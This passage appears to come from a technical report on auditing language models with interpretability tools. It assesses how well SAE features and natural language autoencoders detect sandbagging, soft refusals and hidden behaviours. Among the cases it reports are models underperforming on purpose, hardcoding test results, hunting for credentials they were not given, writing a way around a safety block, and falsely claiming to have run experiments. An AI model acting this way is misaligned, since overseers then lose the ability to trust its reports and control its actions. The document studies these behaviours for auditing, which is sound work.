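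The refusal-labelled feature caused most of the wrong answers, which were soft refusals that a reader could recognise only by knowing the right answers. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have found 129 ordinary-looking answers and a feature that was consistently active. Under a definition that counts only open refusals, every activation would be a false positive. The absence of an open refusal in the output therefore doesn't prove that a refusal feature misfired.

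The finding doesn't make every silent refusal feature suspicious. The model answered perfectly when nobody stated a harmful purpose, and the base model, before chat training, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. An auditor can look for the same pattern by ablating the feature and marking the answers again. Taylor and colleagues did not run this test on feature 57634, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct improved only slightly after training on a correct demonstration, which suggests that ablating the feature would hardly raise the model's scores.

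### Features with unexpected effects

The refuse-and-redirect feature had an effect consistent with its description, but labels are often less helpful. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features whose activations match the tokens they promote from features whose promoted tokens match their effect on the model's writing. The second kind worked much better for steering than the first, which was relatively ineffective even when the features looked relevant to the intended concept.

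In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a 2025 ICML workshop poster, Deng, Nie and colleagues sorted features by effect instead of by label. They added each feature's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured both harmful answers and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The features that most increased mistaken refusals concerned political content, blame and other negative or sensitive topics. Features for sentence structure kept both harmful answers and mistaken refusals low.

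The workshop abstract of *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that intervening with one feature reduced mistaken refusals while preserving safety and general capability. One feature can therefore sometimes correct over-refusal, but this doesn't show that the feature causes it, since adjusting a sentence-structure feature could offset a problem that arises elsewhere. An auditor who searched the labels for "refuse" would have missed such a feature.

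A test on deliberate underperformance produced an even stranger result. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same Goodfire SAE that Taylor and colleagues used. The researchers took 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model scored 58.6% when told to do its best and 15.6% when told to underperform. They then steered the underperforming model with 15 hand-picked features, up and down, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

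$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

A steered score of 37.1% would therefore be a recovery of 50%. Some features related to evaluation or sandbagging recovered about as much as features for expertise and truthfulness, and more than unrelated features. But raising a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers could not explain why. Some features they expected to help, including one about emphasising accuracy and truthfulness, had no significant effect.

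Disruption may account for part of the recovery. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, compared with the underperforming model's 15.6%. Any disruption that made the model guess instead of following its instructions would therefore show a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43, or about 22%. The researchers suggest that steering may only have added "more targeted noise". A sentence telling the model that it was deployed and not under evaluation was also effective, without any intervention on features.

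*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, concludes that steering with features related to evaluation can partially uncover sandbagging. That is a reasonable claim about finding hidden ability, but the result is much weaker evidence about which features suppressed the ability, because an emoticon feature can pass the same test. The model was also following an instruction to fail, and a model trained to sandbag might respond differently.

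### Predicting errors and causing them

A feature that is more active on the questions a model gets wrong may only reflect the questions' difficulty, format or answer position. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested whether features that predict errors also cause them. They used eight multiple-choice datasets and two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B.

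The features did predict errors. Classifiers that read them just before the answer gave a wrongly answered question a higher error score than a correctly answered one about 72% of the time. The researchers then discarded features that depended too much on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the options or the topic. They selected 55 of the rest for intervention, partly by how each feature's direction aligned with the right and wrong answer letters.

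Each feature was set to zero, set to its average, or raised by one of three amounts. For each change, the margin between the model's scores for the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer was measured. Changing the selected features at the question or option tokens moved this margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, somewhat more than the 0.146 for the random active features used as controls.

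In 41,280 interventions at those tokens, the selected features corrected only 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. At the final token of the prompt, the random features moved the margin more than the selected ones did.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, lowering one feature corrected most of the errors, and the effect had a consistent direction and a plausible mechanism. In Gemma, the features predicted errors, but changing them gave no net improvement, as one would expect if the models mostly hadn't learned the answers. The models and methods differ too much to set a threshold from these two results. Still, an auditor who suspects that a feature is suppressing correct answers should expect ablation to improve the score, not just change some answers.

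Scores used to select features can exaggerate the features' effects. Guo and colleagues compared one association-based score with the measured effect of small amounts of steering. For the features it ranked highest, the score was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of them. Even steering by as much as the feature's maximum activation changed the model's most likely first answer token in only 2% to 7% of cases.

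The effect can also depend on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes earlier findings that steering can affect inputs differently, sometimes with the opposite of the intended effect. An auditor should repeat the ablation on reworded prompts and report the results separately for each kind of test, because an average near zero could hide a feature that makes the model withhold answers on a hacking exercise but has no effect elsewhere.

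### Combining prediction and intervention

The decision table below combines the ablation result with the earlier measurement of whether the feature predicts open or soft refusals. "Changes the output" means that ablating the feature has a clearly larger effect than ablating comparable active features, on the audit prompts where the feature fired without an open refusal.

| | Ablation changes the output | Ablation does not change the output |
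|---|---|---|
| **Feature predicts refusals** | The label has good support. If the answers become more complete or accurate, the feature was contributing to soft refusal. If only the chance of an open refusal falls, it was a refusal signal that other features outweighed. | The feature is a detector of refusals or of something that accompanies them, such as harmful topics. It has no demonstrated role in these answers. Ablate related features together before ruling one out. |
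| **Feature does not predict refusals** | The label is probably wrong, but the feature does something. The changed answers show whether it affects tone, format or the help the model gives. Better scores still need an explanation. | The activation is very probably an empty signal. It gives no reason to suspect the model. |

The kind of change matters more than its size. If ablation removes a warning from an answer about paracetamol but leaves the dose the same, the feature affects caution, and the model was not withholding help. If ablation corrects a wrong dose, the auditor has found a serious problem, regardless of how the feature is labelled.

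The table omits steering up because it can't move a feature from one column to the other. Steering up can show that a feature can produce refusals, which supports the label, but the model may have given the same answers without the feature. A feature that produces refusals when raised but changes nothing when ablated belongs in the right-hand column.

An auditor needs both results to choose a cell. The row is unknown if the test set contains no refusals, and the column is unknown if the audit includes no interventions. Both are unknown for feature 57634 in the published logs. If only one more experiment is possible, ablating the feature on those logs would be the better choice, because it could reveal withheld answers even in transcripts without refusals.

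## Weighing and reporting feature evidence in an audit

An auditor can use prediction and ablation tests to learn what one feature does, but the verdict is about the whole model. How much a finding should change the verdict depends on how much more often it appears in models with the behaviour being audited for than in harmless ones.

### From a feature to the odds on a model

In the auditing game, two of the five models were sandbagging. An auditor who knew only this would give each model a 40% probability of sandbagging, or odds of 2 to 3. Bayes' rule updates the odds when new evidence $E$ arrives:

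$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid H)}$$

$S$ means the model is sandbagging, and $H$ means it is harmless. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is sandbagging than if it is harmless.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of sandbagging, starting from 40% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
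| 1.2 | 44% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 57% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 87% | 9.2% |
| 13.5 | 90% | 12.0% |

The game required 90% confidence to label a model a sandbagger. Reaching that threshold from a starting probability of 40% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Sandbagging may be much rarer outside a game. If one model in 100 sandbags, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten still leaves a 91% chance that the model is not sandbagging.

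The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of finding the evidence in a harmless model. If a refusal-labelled feature tops the list in half of all harmless models, the ratio is at most 2, even if one does so in every sandbagging model. Nobody knows the real proportion. On the game's tests, Taylor and colleagues found such a feature in first place for the one harmless model they examined, and in the top ten for only one of the two sandbaggers. Three models are far too few for an estimate, but I see no reason in these results to put the ratio much above 1.

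The ratio also depends on how the auditor searched. In the earlier example, with 48 alarming labels among 1,500 active features, a top 50 chosen at random would include at least one alarming label 81% of the time. If the auditor would have reported any of the 48, the ratio is at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

Related features shouldn't count as separate evidence. If five refusal-labelled features each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, multiplying the ratios gives about 2.5, which raises a probability of 40% to 62%. But if all five are responding to the subject of hacking, the auditor has only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to 44%.

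A likelihood ratio near ten would require a result that harmless models rarely produce. Suppose that in half of sandbagging models and 5% of harmless ones, ablating a refusal feature raises test scores far more than ablating comparable features does. These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a low rate in harmless models is plausible because they have little hidden ability for an ablation to release.

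### AuditBench

AuditBench measures how much a list of features helps an auditor who can follow up on it. Sheshadri and colleagues made its 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model in which feature 57634 ranked first. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that added a penalty for confessions.

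The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. A language model graded the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent ran 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

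| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many varied user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers that the tool begins and the model continues | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the agent read all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. The improvement over chat was largest for models trained on documents. On models trained with the stricter method on conversations, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

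SAEs gave little benefit, even though the tool dropped tokens whose features shared no theme and removed features for syntax and other low-level patterns. The theme filter scores each token from 0 to 1, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 after trying 11 values on 12 models whose behaviours they knew. Their description of the tool includes no comparison with the unmodified Llama model, so a feature that is strong in every version of Llama could pass both filters.

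Noisy tools sometimes made the agent worse. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misalignment they did not have, and agents pursued the false confessions. On the models that were easiest to audit, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

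Neither of these tools is an SAE, so they are only indirect evidence that a misleading feature label would divert an agent. In the SAE example that Sheshadri and colleagues give, the agents missed a lead. The model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, and the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about coding and did not find the cheating.

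SAEs did help with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 of 16. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about once in 130 such comparisons. This evidence is weaker because the example was chosen from 56 models, and the model was also one of the 12 used to tune the tool. But the agent's questions followed from the features, so luck is a less likely explanation. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

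AuditBench can't show how often features lead to false accusations, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. It also includes no sandbagging. The closest behaviour to soft refusal is withholding information from users who might harm animals, and the agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone.

### Leads or distractions

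An auditor can use a refusal-labelled feature as a lead without assuming that its label is correct. Checking a false lead takes some time, but missing a hidden behaviour may be far worse. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour, so the internal evidence only had to suggest a useful test.

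Others doubt that such leads are worth the time when prompting works equally well. One commenter on the LessWrong post by Sheshadri and colleagues announcing AuditBench called the results a "meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. The commenter had expected tools that read activations to have an advantage, because the models had learned to resist questioning but not to resist those tools. Another commenter agreed, but thought the results counted mainly against current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

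*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt feature evidence. In the study, an agent tried to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training. SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success in any configuration. They showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE had been trained on generic text, whereas agents in earlier work succeeded with an SAE trained on the odd model's own training data. An auditor may therefore get good leads only about subjects that the SAE's training text covered.

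The value of a lead depends on what other methods could find the behaviour. If one lead in 20 is real and each takes two hours to check, the auditor spends an average of 40 hours per discovery. That is reasonable if nothing else would work, but wasteful if ten hours of varied prompting would. Most of AuditBench's behaviours appear in the model's answers once someone asks the right question. Features would be most useful for a model like Cedar, where transcript reading and prompting both missed the sandbagging, but Cedar's top ten features included no refusal-labelled one. It therefore makes sense to begin with varied prompting, and to pursue a refusal-labelled feature when it suggests a specific test that is quick to run.

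### How Anthropic corroborated free-text readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly study an alternative to fixed labels, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a new description for each activation. An NLA has two language models: one turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance, but training does not directly check whether the text is true. Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, so an NLA can produce similar plausible guesses.

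Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treated the readings as hypotheses and tested them in other ways. The table gives examples from Claude Opus 4.6, including some from early versions.

| Reading | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" | Change the reading to "mouse", rebuild both activations and steer with the difference | The rhyme changed about half the time |
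| The model thinks an English-speaking user is really Russian | Replace "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and search the training data | The model still replied in Russian, and the data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| The model worked out 491 before a rigged tool returned 492 | Trace which features affected the answer | The model's own answer outweighed the tool's |
| The model knows that even numbers earn a reward | Change "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and steer | The model gave more of the odd numbers the user wanted than with a random vector |

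The rigged tool also produced a reading that could have misled an auditor in the same way as a refusal label. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492, and the readings at that token referred to deception. Readings at earlier tokens did not, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who searched the readings for "deception" and ignored their position could have reported a deliberate lie.

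The readings often contained false statements about the text, and further training did not make these errors rarer. For example, one reading included the name of a Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, did not mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check such statements against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's beliefs. The error rates therefore don't apply to those claims, which matter most in an audit.

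Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected for one belief, that the model is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any reading referred to an evaluation. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The subject of the conversation caused these false alarms, as it often does with refusal features.

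The researchers took this 4% (two flags in 50 transcripts) as an approximate noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But the 95% interval for the noise level runs from about 1% to 13%, so a rate just above 5% could still be noise. Their other checks are more convincing. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic did not raise it in any of 11 evaluations.

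Agents with an NLA also did better at explaining the odd version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they still usually failed. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives success rates of 12 to 15% with an NLA and under 3% without one.

### Checks in two 2026 system cards

Anthropic used SAE features in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview and NLA readings in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table compares the checks reported for the main white-box analyses.

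| Check | Mythos Preview (SAE features) | Mythos 5.1 (NLA readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts examined | Regular samples from training | Mostly ones that monitoring had already flagged |
| Baseline | 99th percentile of a calibration set | None reported |
| Human review | The most concerning groups | Groups of findings |
| Causal test | Steering, for some features | None reported |
| Share of false alarms | Not reported | Not reported |

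The steering tests on Mythos Preview show why a causal check is worth the effort. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic lowered the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Raising it also reduced the searching, but often because the model stopped and refused, so the feature could cause refusals even though its label does not mention them.

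In another session, features for policy violations and secrecy fired while the model wrote a way around a safety block, but the free-text readings described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought doing so was wrong. This narrow claim is appropriate because the features' labels suggest guilt.

The September analysis is harder to weigh because it has no comparison with ordinary transcripts. In one example, Mythos 5.1 wrote that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code. The readings at that point described an invented experiment. The transcript alone proves that the claim was false, so the readings are useful only as evidence of whether the model knew this. Anthropic considered the findings unremarkable compared with those from earlier models and found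 no sign of significant misalignment in them.

To check for sandbagging, Anthropic relied on the model's outputs. A grader model read 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, 500 of them from a version without safeguards, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This method avoids false positives from feature labels, but it could miss a model that imitated a weaker one as well as Cedar did.

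### A reporting template

Readers of an audit can judge a feature finding only if they know which tests the feature has passed. The table below lists the strongest claim that each level of evidence supports. For each row, the feature must also have passed the tests in the rows above.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| An alarming label and a high rank | There is something to investigate |
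| More active than on matched harmless tasks and in harmless fine-tuned models | The model processes these tests unusually |
| Predicts refusals on new prompts, with precision given for open and soft refusals | The feature detects refusals or something that accompanies them |
| Ablation changes the answers more than ablating comparable features does | The feature influences these answers |
| Ablation makes answers more accurate or complete, and a separate test confirms the hidden ability | The model withholds ability or help on these tests |

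Even the last claim does not show that the model is deliberately underperforming. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers when a user stated a harmful purpose, but this is a soft refusal and may result from its safety training.

The completed template for feature 57634 uses the published results. "Not tested" means that Taylor and colleagues report no such test.

| Field | Entry for feature 57634 |
|---|---|
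| Feature and SAE | 57634 in Goodfire's SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, layer 50 |
| Label | "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request" |
| Source of the label | Supplied with Goodfire's SAE. Comparison with a rival label: not tested |
| Everyday prompts | Outside the top 20 |
| Audit tests | First in the unmodified model |
| Matched harmless tasks | Not tested |
| Other models | Second in Oak and outside the top ten in Cedar. Harmless fine-tuned models: not tested |
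| Precision for open refusals | Probably below 0.5% on these tests. Other prompts: not tested |
| Precision for soft refusals | Not tested |
| Sensitivity | Not tested |
| Ablation and steering | Not tested |
| Rival explanations | The subject of hacking, a formal tone, a label that is too narrow: not tested |
| Evidence of hidden ability | Scores rose only slightly after training on a correct demonstration |
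| Strongest claim allowed | There is something to investigate |

An auditor who found the same result in an unfamiliar model could report it like this: "A feature labelled as explaining a refusal was the most active feature on these tests, although the model did not openly refuse. We have not tested whether the feature affects the answers, and it has not changed our verdict."
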